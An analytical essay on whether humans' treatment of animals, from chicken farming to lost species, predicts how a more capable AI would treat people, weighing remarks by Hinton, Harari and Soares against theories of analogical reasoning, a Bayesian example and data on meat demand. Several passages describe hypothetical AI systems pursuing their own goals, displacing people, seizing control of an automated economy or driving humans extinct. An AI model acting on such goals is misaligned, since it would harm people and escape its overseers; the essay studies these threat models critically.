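# Whether human treatment of animals is evidence about how AI would treat humans

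## The comparison and the people who make it

Humans understand their surroundings, plan ahead and control events far better than other animals do, and the lives of many animals now depend on human decisions. Some researchers and writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to surpass humans in the same ways, and they often say it might then treat humans as humans treat chickens, cattle or ants. They are comparing two capability gaps, which are large differences in the power to understand, plan and control a shared environment. The gap between humans and animals already exists, and they look to it for guidance about the gap that may open between AI and humans.

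People who compare how AI might treat humans with how humans treat animals don't all draw the same lessons from the comparison. The best-known public statements of 2025 and 2026 involve different animals and outcomes, and the speakers are not equally confident.

### Chickens, cows and lost species

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who spent decades developing the neural networks behind today's AI, gave the most compact version of the comparison in June 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), he argues that humans could not stop a machine smarter than themselves from getting rid of them if it wanted to, so researchers should work on making sure that it never wants to. Anyone who wants to know what life is like "when you're not the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken", he says. His host, Steven Bartlett, brings up his French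 bulldog, who has no idea where Bartlett goes in the morning, and Hinton agrees that the gap will be like that. Hinton also points out that babies control mothers who are much smarter than they are, because a mother can't bear the crying, and he has since proposed building something like maternal instincts into machines. He then turns to a tiger cub, which is cute and cuddly, but whose owner had better be sure that it will never want to kill anyone when it grows up. The weaker parties in these examples fare very differently, since people eat chickens, keep bulldogs as pets and mostly give babies what they want.

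Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, compares humans' future position under AI to that of cattle. On the podcast *The Rest Is Politics* in September 2026, he imagined explaining to a cow that the company that owns her has gone bankrupt because of bond prices and the value of the dollar, so her owners are killing her. The cow would understand none of this. "In 10 years, we could be the cows," he concluded, according to Plant Based News. He was firmer in an *Economist* interview that also ran as Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, where he called the ignorance of cows and chickens about finance "likely to be our position in ten years". In an interview with Daniel Stach of Czech Television, covered in NDTV Profit's *Why Yuval Noah Harari Believes Humans Will Be The 'Cows'*, he gave a range of ten or twenty years. The quotation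 from that interview that made headlines, "We are the cows of the future", was his agreement with a suggestion from Stach, according to Business Today's *'There won't be money anymore'*.

Harari fears a loss of understanding, which he calls "collective dementia" in Business Today's *Sapiens author warns* and considers a much bigger danger than killer robots. The cow in his podcast story dies, but his comparison with humans concerns only her ignorance.

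Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects something much worse. The institute is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In an interview with Tucker Carlson of 11 September 2026, which Secondo Piano News' *Perché l'IA è pericolosa?* (2026) gives in Italian, he says that humanity would most likely die out as a side effect of whatever uncontrolled machines went on to do, much as humans wiped out many other species without hating them. In a television interview he spoke of AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal", gathering power and consuming resources until people could no longer live in the world, with the excuse "Sorry, it's nothing personal". Soares is comparing people mainly to animals that lost their habitat, and hardly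 at all to farmed animals.

Lindsey Soffes quotes the television remarks in *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (1 October 2026), an essay for Rise for Animals, an American group that campaigns against experiments on animals. She also quotes one of the news anchors, who poisons the ants in her kitchen without hating them and expects a smarter AI to apply the same logic to humans. Soffes writes that "human farming", in which AI would breed, hold, use and slaughter people as commodities and labour, may be more frightening than extinction. She argues that harms done to one group usually spread to others, and she cites a documentary's claim that AI already does the feeding and slaughter on some farms. If the claim is right, such farms show that machines can farm animals for human customers, but not why a machine would want to farm people.

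### The second species argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match humans across the whole range of mental work. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) starts from the premise that AGIs "would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans" and concludes, "That's scary." He calls this the "second species" argument and often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk from AI. He also likes to say that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He acknowledges that the argument is "very far from airtight logic".

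The argument's main weakness is that its premise covers power but leaves out motive. A stronger species is frightening only if it might want things that conflict with human interests. Carlsmith addresses motive in a footnote, with a point he adds if there is time. If superintelligent AIs end up pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, he says, humans won't be able to stop them. Most of the disagreement is about how likely AIs are to end up with such goals, and the existence of a more powerful species doesn't settle that.

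Carlsmith himself notes a further weakness when he discusses a related argument that compares AI to aliens on their way to Earth. Humans get to build these aliens, whereas chimpanzees had no say in what humans would be like.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes what he calls the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by accident, to the lineage that led to humans, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans choose. Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. He treats this as a problem to solve, which implies that the less intelligent party does not have to share the gorillas' fate.

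Carlsmith spends part of the rest of his essay complaining about how much the story of rival species leaves out. He compares Craig Foster, a filmmaker who befriended an octopus off South Africa, with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzlies before one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Treadwell's mistake was to see kinship where the bear had at most an interest in food. Carlsmith thinks it would be another mistake to picture AI as the bear. A bear understands very little of the person in front of it, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI would know people better than they know themselves, though that wouldn't guarantee it would be merciful.

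### Farmed animals and more capable machines

Hinton's chicken and Harari's cow are farm animals, and most farm animals live on industrial farms, which few people have seen from the inside. Industrial farming, also called factory farming, means raising large numbers of animals in close confinement to produce meat, eggs or milk at low cost. A single shed may hold tens of thousands of chickens, bred to reach slaughter weight in about six weeks. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who argues for phasing out industrial farming, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that its industries are among the worst humans have built.

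According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, people killed more than 80 billion land animals a year in the early 2020s, or roughly ten for every person alive. About nine in ten were chickens. Farmed fish are harder to count because governments record them by weight. Mood and colleagues (*Animal Welfare*, 2023) divided the recorded tonnage by the typical weight of each kind of fish at slaughter and estimated that 78 to 171 billion were killed in 2019. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that about three quarters of farmed land animals and nearly all farmed fish live in industrial systems, though this figure is rougher than the slaughter counts because few countries publish data on how their animals live. These totals are a good reason to care about the subject. As evidence about AI, though, 80 billion deaths a year are closer to one observation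 than to 80 billion, because a single species does all the killing, mostly for one reason.

Nobody has yet built the machines in the comparison. Soares calls them superintelligence, which he defines in Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. In the Carlson interview he includes persuasion and charisma in intelligence, which he describes as whatever humans have and mice lack. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he treats it as the ability to predict the world and steer it. He also warns that the size of a gap in intelligence may be hard to foresee. In a conversation with the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, he observes that a chimpanzee's brain is very close to a human's, yet humans can do far more, and that someone watching primates evolve would have struggled to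 say when one of them was about to build a civilisation.

Harari explains the gap between humans and animals differently. He says that one person is not much stronger or smarter than other animals, and that humans took over the planet by building banks, courts, states and religions, which let millions of strangers cooperate. He also says AI is better suited to running such institutions than people are. On Soares's account AI would gain its advantage mainly through invention, but on Harari's it could gain one through administration, perhaps well before any machine outdid the best human at everything.

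Both accounts lead towards an economy in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Machines today need people to supply their electricity and chips. Rzeczpospolita's *Przestał odkładać na emeryturę ze strachu przed AI* (in Polish) reports that Soares thinks the turning point will come when AI can manage an automated economy by itself and no longer needs people for these. Hinton makes the same point with a story about a company run by the former chief executive's dim son. A brilliant assistant carries out his wishes so well that he feels in charge, and all goes well until she wonders why the company needs him.

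A stronger party can harm a weaker one in several ways, and the speakers do not all have the same one in mind. Three terms keep them apart:

- **Use** is harm done because the stronger party wants the weaker party's body, produce or labour. A chicken farmer kills the bird for its meat.
- **Displacement** is harm done because the weaker party occupies land or consumes resources that the stronger party wants, or is no longer worth keeping. Orangutans lose their forest when a company plants oil palms on it.
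- **Neglect** means acting without giving weight to another's welfare, with no wish to harm. A motorist on a summer evening kills hundreds of insects and never thinks of them.

Use and neglect can occur together, since a chicken company uses its birds and may also neglect their welfare. The distinction is still useful for comparing Soffes, who fears that AI would use people, with Soares, who describes displacement that results from neglect. On Clearer Thinking, Soares says that if AIs care nothing for people and put the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Hinton's chicken comparison seems a poor fit for the question he was answering, which was about extinction. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people want to eat them.

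### What a speaker may mean

Speakers can put the comparison to four uses, and each needs a different amount of support.

Hinton uses the chicken and the bulldog as illustrations, to give his listeners some sense of being the weaker party. His estimate of the danger doesn't rest on either animal. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, calls the figure "just gut", and says that people cannot yet estimate such probabilities because they have never had to deal with anything smarter than themselves. These illustrations can mislead, but they aren't forecasts that later events could prove wrong.

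Carlsmith and Russell offer something closer to a proof of possibility. The history of chimpanzees and gorillas shows that greater intelligence does not always bring greater kindness, and that a species can lose control of its future to another without a war. One case is enough to show this, so the claim is hard to dispute, but an outcome that has happened once may still be very unlikely to happen again under different conditions.

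IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* reports that Soares, in a conversation with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, put the chance of human extinction from AI in less than a decade above 50 per cent. He uses extinct species to illustrate how this might happen, but they are only part of his reason for expecting it. He relies more on the argument that companies cannot reliably give AI the goals they intend, because they tune trillions of numbers until it performs but do not understand why it then behaves as it does. He told Carlson that his position was like betting on the chess champion Magnus Carlsen against an ordinary player, where it is easy to name the winner but hard to name the piece that will give checkmate. Harari also makes predictions, with dates, but he predicts that people will be baffled, which could happen even if machines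 kept them healthy and rich. Soffes says only that the farming of humans "may be" ahead.

Soffes's essay is also a rebuke, which is better supported than her forecast. She wants readers to notice that they fear being treated the way they defend treating other animals, and to stop treating animals that way. The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn makes a related criticism in a passage from a Vox article that beSpacific's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* reproduces. She says that people denied for centuries that animals were conscious because animals supposedly lacked reason, and now comfort themselves that feeling, which they share with animals, sets them above clever machines. This criticism of human conduct would stand even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Soffes links her rebuke to her forecast by claiming that AI picks up human attitudes to animals from human writing,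 but only the forecast depends on that claim.

Listeners and writers easily mistake one meaning of the comparison for another. Soares talks about machines that use up what people need to live. Soffes quotes him and concludes that AI experts have "conceded" that speciesism, giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, is bound up with the oppression of people. But Soares made no such concession when he said that machines might not care.

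The next sections test the prediction because it depends more than the other three meanings on how similar humans under AI would be to animals under humans.

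## When an analogy counts as evidence

The people who predict from the treatment of animals rarely spell out the steps. Written in full, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans far exceed other animals in capability, and they control the lives of many of them.
2. This capability gap, and nothing peculiar to humans, explains why humans treat animals badly.
3. A more capable AI would have motives that led it to act on such a gap in the same way.
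4. No other relation between a stronger and a weaker party is a better guide to how AI would treat humans.

Therefore an AI much more capable than humans would probably treat humans badly.

The word "badly" covers use, displacement and neglect, which makes the conclusion as easy to reach as possible. To conclude that AI would farm people, as Soffes fears, one needs narrower versions of premises 2 and 3, which are harder to defend.

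Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, though people do argue about how humans came to be in charge. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page by Katja Grace and colleagues, lists several objections to the idea that intelligence was the cause ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them, and a calculator does sums better than anyone without dominating people. Humans may also owe their position more to culture than to individual intelligence, which is close to Harari's view. These are reasons to doubt that a clever AI would automatically gain control over people, but they don't affect the argument above, whose conclusion concerns an AI that already has more power than people.

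Carlsmith's "second species" argument concludes from AI's power that we should fear it, without a premise about motive. Premises 2 to 4 are meant to supply that missing step, and the whole dispute is about them.

Humans probably mistreat animals because the capability gap gives them the power to do so and fairly ordinary motives lead them to use it. A family that eats pork and lets the dog sleep on the sofa has about the same capability gap with the pig as with the dog, so the gap alone doesn't explain the difference in treatment. On the strongest reading of premise 2, a large enough gap would make any mind treat weaker minds badly, and premise 3 would follow without anyone asking what an AI wants. If motives matter too, someone has to show that an AI would have motives of that kind, which makes premise 3 the hardest of the four to establish.

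The argument includes premise 4 because Hinton's babies and bulldogs are also weaker parties. Choosing which past cases to forecast from is called the reference class problem, and no formula solves it.

### Hesse's requirements

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form of arguments by analogy. A source case and a target case are alike in some known ways, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. Here the source is the relationship between humans and animals, the target is the relationship between AI and humans, and the further feature is bad treatment.

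Many bad arguments have this form, and Bartha writes that nobody has found an acceptable rule for picking out the good ones. The obvious rule, counting likenesses, is unreliable because nobody can say how many properties a thing has, and people who argue by analogy tend to list the likenesses that suit them. John Stuart Mill relied on such a count when he argued that two things that agree in nine of ten known properties will probably agree in any other property nine times out of ten. The rule also counts likenesses that are worthless as evidence. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of equal length to do so. The swans and lines lack a relevant similarity, which is a likeness in something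 that causes the predicted outcome.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse looked for relevant similarities by listing the two cases side by side in columns. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha 2015) reproduces her simplest example, which compares the Earth with the Moon. Both are spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. The Earth has humans, and the question is whether the Moon does too. Hesse called the likenesses and differences between the columns horizontal relations, and the connections within a column, which are usually causal, vertical relations. She took three more terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The known likenesses are the positive analogy, the known differences are the negative analogy, and the neutral analogy consists of facts about the source (here, the Earth) that may or may not have a counterpart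 in the target (the Moon).

The vertical relations matter most. People need air to breathe, so the missing atmosphere outweighs the shared shape and would outweigh many more similarities like it.

The comparison with animals looks like this in Hesse's columns:

| Humans and animals | AI and humans | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans far exceed animals in capability | AI far exceeds humans (assumed) | Positive |
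| Humans can override what animals want | AI can override what humans want (assumed) | Positive |
| Animals had no say in what humans would be like | Humans build and train AI | Negative |
| Humans eat animals | AI does not eat | Negative |
| Many humans give animals' welfare little weight | Unknown | Neutral |
| Humans treat many animals badly | Unknown (the prediction) | Neutral |

Both likenesses concern power. Everything to do with motive is either unknown or a difference.

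One of Hesse's three requirements for an acceptable analogy is that the two cases share some observable likeness, which she called material analogy. The comparison with animals can't meet this requirement, because nobody has built the AI in question and its capability is assumed. Bartha thinks the requirement is too strict, since mathematicians reason well by analogy without observing anything, and most people would probably waive it here. Even then, a forecast drawn from the comparison holds only if the assumed gap in capability between AI and humans appears.

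She also required that the vertical relations be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense". Humans' capability helps to cause their treatment of animals, since people who couldn't build fences or sheds couldn't run a chicken farm. But the forecast needs a cause of the bad treatment from the source case, and the ability to build a shed is only part of such a cause.

Bartha finds this requirement too strict as well, and gives Benjamin Franklin as a counterexample. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its crooked path. He knew that pointed objects attracted the fluid and guessed that they would attract lightning. He could not say what linked the twelve properties to this attraction, but there was a strong correlation, and Bartha accepts that as enough. A correlation might support the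 comparison with animals in the same way, but finding one would require looking at many dominant species to see whether their treatment of others got worse as the gap grew. Only one species has ever dominated the others to this degree. Franklin could also test his guess ("Let the experiment be made," he wrote), but nobody wants to settle the question about AI by experiment.

Hesse's remaining requirement was that the target case must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. Physicists once explained the conduction of heat by comparing it with the flow of a fluid. In Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Bartha objects that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, and the comparison with animals supports him. The human appetite for meat is essential to the prediction that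 AI would raise people for food, so that prediction fails because AI has no such appetite. The appetite is irrelevant to the prediction that AI would clear people off land it wanted for power stations. It is harder to say whether it is essential that humans build AI, while animals did not build humans. This difference matters a great deal if builders can choose their machines' motives, but Soares's main argument is that they can't do so reliably.

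### Bartha's two conditions

Bartha's own account, the articulation model, starts from the vertical relations and ignores the overall number of likenesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good analogical argument has to meet two conditions. First, the arguer must show a prior association, meaning a clear connection in the source case between the known likenesses and the feature to be predicted. Second, there must be potential for generalisation, meaning reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no known difference that would break it.

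Bartha gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so someone might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. He would have that person write down the proof for rectangles, list the facts it relies on, and check whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions.

An analogy between how humans treat animals and how AI would treat humans depends on why humans treat animals badly. The simplest explanation is that humans are much more capable. In the 1980s, Todd Davies and Stuart Russell worked on analogies that rest on what they called determination rules, in which some features of a thing determine another. If a used car's year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine its value to a buyer, then two cars that match on all six must be worth the same. "The capability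 gap determines the treatment" would be such a rule. Pigs and dogs refute it, because they are about equally far below their owners in capability but their owners treat them very differently.

A better candidate is that humans treat animals badly when they have the power to, gain something by it, and give the animals' welfare little weight. This fits the chicken, the orangutan and the insect on the windscreen, and it explains why most people don't harm dogs. It also passes Bartha's check on the target case, since nobody has shown that an advanced AI would gain nothing by harming people, or that it would care about them.

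The comparison seems to meet Bartha's conditions, but he intends them to show only that a hypothesis is plausible in the sense of deserving investigation, which he distinguishes from being probable to some degree. A hypothesis can be plausible in this sense even if we don't know whether AI would have these motives. This uncertainty seriously weakens a forecast, though, because not knowing that AI would lack the motives gives no idea how likely it is to have them.

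An analogy can support a modest claim without supporting a stronger one. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might be inhabited. The philosopher Susan Stebbing later found this argument suggestive because Reid claimed so little, while Mill dismissed it because people knew so little about the other planets. Carlsmith's "That's scary" is as modest as Reid's claim, so Stebbing's leniency suits it. A forecast that AI would *probably* treat people badly claims much more, and Mill's objection applies fully to it.

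Greater similarity doesn't always strengthen an analogy either. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so Mars might have had simple life too. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but life was more likely on the ancient planet because cold hinders it. Similarly, some human traits, such as pity for animals and the willingness to give up meat, limit the harm humans do to animals. An AI that was more like humans might share those traits, so the similarity wouldn't necessarily make it more likely to mistreat humans.

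Galileo's argument that the Moon has mountains is an example of a strong analogy. Through his telescope, he saw points of light on the Moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, as happens on Earth when the rising sun lights the peaks first. He could trust that light and shadow worked the same way in both places, and he had also seen the points of light. The comparison with animals might supply a similar general principle about what powerful beings do when they want something and don't care who is in the way. But applying it to a particular AI would also take direct evidence, like Galileo's points of light, that the AI wants such things and doesn't care, and studying how humans treat animals won't provide that.

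### The comparison in numbers

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the weak points easier to see. Hypothesis G is that stronger minds *generally* treat weaker ones badly. Hypothesis S is that the treatment depends on the stronger party's *specific* motives. In this example, someone gives G a probability of 0.3 and S a probability of 0.7 before considering animals. All the numbers in the example are invented to show which ones matter.

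The evidence, E, is that humans treat animals badly. If G is true, this was very likely, say 0.9. If S is true, its probability depends on how strongly human motives in particular push towards bad treatment. Someone who thinks that people's taste for meat and their need for farmland make it fairly likely anyway might say 0.6. The theorem then gives:

P(G given E) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

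The probability of G has risen only from 0.3 to 0.39, even though the evidence is grim. Suppose instead that human motives made bad treatment very surprising, so that its probability under S was only 0.1. The probability of G would then rise to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between its two probabilities, which is 1.5 in the first version and 9 in the second. If human motives made the treatment of animals just as likely as G does, the ratio would be 1 and the probability of G would stay at 0.3, however many animals suffered. The comparison is therefore strong evidence only for people who find it hard to explain the treatment of animals by specifically human motives.

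To get a forecast about AI, suppose the probability that humans fare badly under a more capable AI is 0.8 if G is true and 0.3 if S is true. Before the evidence from animals, the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. The evidence raises it to 0.50 if human motives largely explain the treatment of animals, or to 0.70 if they don't.

Someone like Soares, who expects AI to end up with dangerous goals for reasons unconnected with animals, might put the probability that humans fare badly at 0.7 even under S. The forecast would then start at 0.73, and with the ratio of 1.5 the evidence from animals would raise it only to 0.74. That may be why Soares can use extinct species as illustrations without relying on them much as evidence.

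The example could mislead because, for simplicity, it treats human and AI motives as unconnected under S, so that learning about human motives gives no information about AI motives. If AI systems pick up human attitudes from human writing, as Soffes believes, human treatment of animals would be evidence about AI even if G were false.

The other simplification concerns what the person already knows. Bayes' theorem describes how to update on new information, but every adult who hears Hinton say "ask a chicken" already knows that people eat chickens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a version of the problem of old evidence. The 0.3 in the example has to be the confidence a person would have in G if they set aside everything they know about animals, which is hard to estimate. If the 0.3 already takes into account how people treat chickens, updating on that treatment counts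 it twice. An analogy can still properly change somebody's mind. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon thought one of the main uses of analogy was to show that a hypothesis was serious enough to deserve a starting probability worth updating. Hinton's remark could reasonably do that for a listener who had never considered that AI might harm people without hating them.

### Eighty billion deaths, one species

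The example above counts the bad treatment of animals as one piece of evidence, which may seem unreasonable when people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year. But if each death counted as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, ten deaths would raise the probability of G from 0.3 to 0.96, and the deaths from one morning would make G almost certain.

The deaths don't count as separate pieces of evidence because they have a common cause. Once somebody knows that humans raise chickens for meat, the next chicken's death is almost certain whether G or S is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it adds almost nothing. A thousand complaints about one landlord are strong evidence about that landlord but weak evidence about landlords in general. Similarly, the number of farmed animals is excellent evidence of what humans do when they can, but weak evidence for G, which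 is a claim about stronger minds in general.

One of the common guidelines Bartha lists for judging analogies is that several analogies with the same conclusion make it stronger. Hinton's chicken, Harari's cow and Russell's gorilla are closer to one analogy than to three, because humans are the stronger party in all of them.

I say closer to one, because human societies don't all treat animals alike. Many Hindus refuse to kill cows, for example, though the capability gap between them and cows is no smaller than it is for Texans. But these differences mostly favour S, since they show treatment changing with motives while the gap stays the same.

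A single case can sometimes support a general claim. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that one careful experiment may be enough when the experimenter controls the materials and has secure background knowledge. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a metal doesn't need to melt the rest, because she knows that the samples are alike in whatever determines the melting point. Nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that powerful minds are alike in whatever determines how they treat the weak, and the assumption is especially doubtful for a machine that people trained on purpose.

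### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Some people conclude that the debate should mostly leave animals out. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) collected ten comparisons that writers and researchers had used for AI, including an alien species, an engineered virus, a sorcerer's apprentice and the Coca-Cola Corporation. He thinks that they "establish almost nothing of importance" about real AI systems, but make listeners think the speaker has a worked-out model of such systems.

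Barnett's main charge is that people choose an analogy for the picture it evokes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, said on a podcast that developing AI was like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee is a fair way to show that an AI *could* turn on the people who raised it, but he sees no strong reason to prefer it to the dog as a guide to whether one plausibly would.

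In Cotra's example, the AI is the animal and people are its keepers, while in Hinton's, people are the chickens. Barnett's criticism still applies. Hinton mentioned a chicken and a bulldog in the same conversation, and a listener who remembers only the bulldog will be much more optimistic about the future than one who remembers only the chicken.

Barnett accepts analogies for explaining a new idea or conveying how a speaker pictures something. He also accepts them as members of a reference class, provided that people look for all the relevant cases, not just the ones that suit them. Otherwise he wants arguments about the details of AI itself. He presents his own expectations as a deliberately evocative picture, which he says is not an argument. In it, AI systems are trained on human writing, selected by people for being pleasant to work with, and "born directly into our society" to fill "largely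 human-shaped holes in our world". He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of 2024 trends.

In a comment on Barnett's post, David Manheim answered that extrapolating from current trends depends on comparison just as much. Nobody can inspect an AI that doesn't exist yet, so anyone who forecasts its behaviour has to start from something familiar, such as an animal or an existing chatbot. Manheim thought an open analogy was better in one respect, because "at least it's clear what the argument is". Someone who extrapolates from current trends leaves the reader to guess why those trends should continue. Another commenter, RobertM, added that analogies help people find out quickly where they disagree.

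I think Manheim is right that forecasters can't avoid comparisons, and Barnett is right that people choose them carelessly. Swapping the chimpanzee for the retriever is a good test because it makes speakers explain their choice. Cotra could reply that humans have domesticated very few species. Barnett replies, in effect, that developers select AI systems for good behaviour much as breeders select dogs. Both replies are claims about causes that people can check against what they know of AI.

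The same test applies to Barnett's extrapolation. Today's AI systems are a better source case than human treatment of chickens in one way, because people built them by roughly the methods they will use to build the next ones. They are a worse one in that they still depend on people and have never been able to do without them. Human treatment of animals involves the large capability gap but not the training. Chris Leong, also commenting on the post, suggested that anyone who offers one analogy should also offer a rival and say where between them AI is likely to fall. For these two analogies, that means asking whether training would still govern a system's behavior once nobody could correct it.

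## Why humans farm animals, and whether an AI would have the same reasons

Premise 2 is that the capability gap, and nothing peculiar to humans, explains why humans treat animals badly. Farming is the natural place to test this, since Hinton and Harari both used farm animals as their example. People farm animals because they want meat, eggs and milk. The conditions on farms need a separate explanation, because demand for eggs doesn't explain why a hen shares a cage with five others when she could lay them in a yard.

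The gap helps make both possible, but humans lived with it long before they farmed anything. The species is roughly 300,000 years old and has kept livestock for only about the last 10,000 years.

### Income and meat

When poor people become richer, they usually buy more meat. *Are We Approaching Peak Meat Consumption?* (Whitton, Bogueva and colleagues, 2021) compared average income with meat consumption, excluding fish, in 35 countries from 2000 to 2019. World consumption rose from 29.5 to 34 kilograms per person. In 26 of the countries, most of them poorer, each extra $9,795 of average annual income went with about one extra kilogram of meat per person a year. In the other nine, which included the United States, Norway and Saudi Arabia, meat consumption no longer followed income. The paper estimated the turning point at about $40,000 per person.

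The line between the two groups is less solid than it looks, because the researchers sorted the countries using the same income and meat figures that they then tested. *Alternative proteins in low- and middle-income countries (LMIC) face a questionable future* gives some independent support for the line. It plots the animal share of protein against income for 164 countries in 2013. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens at about the same $40,000, but only a handful of countries were that rich.

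If meat consumption does level off as countries get richer, that is evidence against the idea that the capability gap between humans and animals drives demand. A country that grows from $40,000 to $80,000 per person gains a good deal of technical power over animals, but its people don't keep eating more of them. They seem to have wanted a certain amount of meat all along and to have stopped eating more once they could afford that amount.

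Both cost and religion limit how much meat people eat. People in Ethiopia and India eat less than five kilograms a year on average. Most Ethiopians eat meat only on special occasions because it costs too much, whereas many Indians who could afford it abstain for religious reasons. Price also affects which animals people eat. *Meat*, a chapter of the OECD's 2026 farm outlook, projects that poultry will supply about two thirds of the growth in world meat consumption by 2035, mainly because it is cheap and farmers can expand production quickly. Roughly two hundred chickens yield as much meat as one steer, so a small change in relative prices can add billions to the number of animals farmed.

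### Where the liking comes from

People may like meat because their ancestors depended on it. In the familiar account, *Homo erectus*, a human ancestor that appeared in Africa around two million years ago, began to eat far more meat, and the richer diet fed a growing brain. *Earliest Archaeological Evidence of Persistent Hominin Carnivory* cites the human gut in support, because chimpanzees have a large intestine suited to fruit and other plants, while humans rely more on the small intestine, as carnivores do. *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* argues from bones 1.84 million years old that early humans reached carcasses while plenty of flesh was left, and that meat was crucial to their evolution.

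Barr and colleagues (2022), in *No sustained increase in zooarchaeological evidence for carnivory*, used published finds to test whether meat-eating increased after *Homo erectus* appeared. According to the University of Utah, where one of the team works, they gathered records from nine research areas in eastern Africa, covering 59 site levels between 2.6 and 1.2 million years old, and counted evidence such as animal bones with cut marks from stone tools. Evidence of butchery does become more common after *Homo erectus* appears, but so do excavated fossils of every kind. Once they corrected for that, they found no lasting increase. *Australopithecus at Sterkfontein did not consume substantial mammalian meat* (2025) reports that nitrogen in the tooth enamel of seven individuals of this earlier relative, from South Africa, pointed to a diet of plants.

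Researchers disagree about whether eating meat drove the growth of the human brain, but both sides can accept that people have eaten some meat for well over a million years, which is enough to explain a taste for it. *Umami as an 'Alimentary' Taste* explains tastes as quick tests of whether to swallow, with sweetness signalling energy and bitterness signalling poison. Umami, the savoury taste of broth and grilled meat, probably signals protein in the same way. Mushrooms and soy sauce have it too, so evolution did not give people a taste specifically for animals.

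At least in rich countries, people farm animals more because they like meat than because they need it for nutrition. Whitton and colleagues calculate that the roughly 100 kilograms of meat an average Australian or American eats in a year contains about 25 kilograms of protein. A 70-kilogram adult needs about 20 kilograms a year from all foods. Meat matters much more to people who live mainly on a starchy crop, because small amounts of it supply iron and vitamin B12. But livestock farming uses a lot of land for the food it produces, taking up 77 per cent of the world's farmland and providing 18 per cent of its food.

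### When the substitute tastes the same

If people farmed animals only for the taste of meat, a convincing substitute should end the practice. Van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto (2026), in *Open-source benchmarking of plant-based and animal meats*, tested how close substitutes have come. They served 121 plant-based products and 14 ordinary meat products to 2,684 American meat-eaters in restaurants in San Francisco and New York. The tasters rated each dish on a seven-point scale without knowing what was in it.

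Meat scored highest in all 14 categories, averaging 5.7, against 5.0 for the best plant-based product in each category and 4.3 for plant-based products overall. The gap ranged from two points for bacon to a tenth of a point for unbreaded chicken fillets. Of the 103 people who compared the best plant-based fillet with real chicken, 40 per cent preferred the chicken, 32 per cent preferred the substitute and 28 per cent rated them equally. The chicken's lead was small enough to be chance.

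Substitutes sell better where they taste better, with 5 to 14 per cent of the market in the categories where they come closest to meat and under 1 per cent where they are furthest from it. Even 14 per cent is far below the half that a tie on taste might suggest. Part of the shortfall arises because most products on the shelf are worse than the best one and many cost more than meat. Habit and identity probably explain another part. Caroline Cotto, one of the researchers, told Grist, an American environmental magazine, that even equal taste and price would not be a "surefire" way to win people over. Grist also reported that Americans connect meat with national identity and masculinity.

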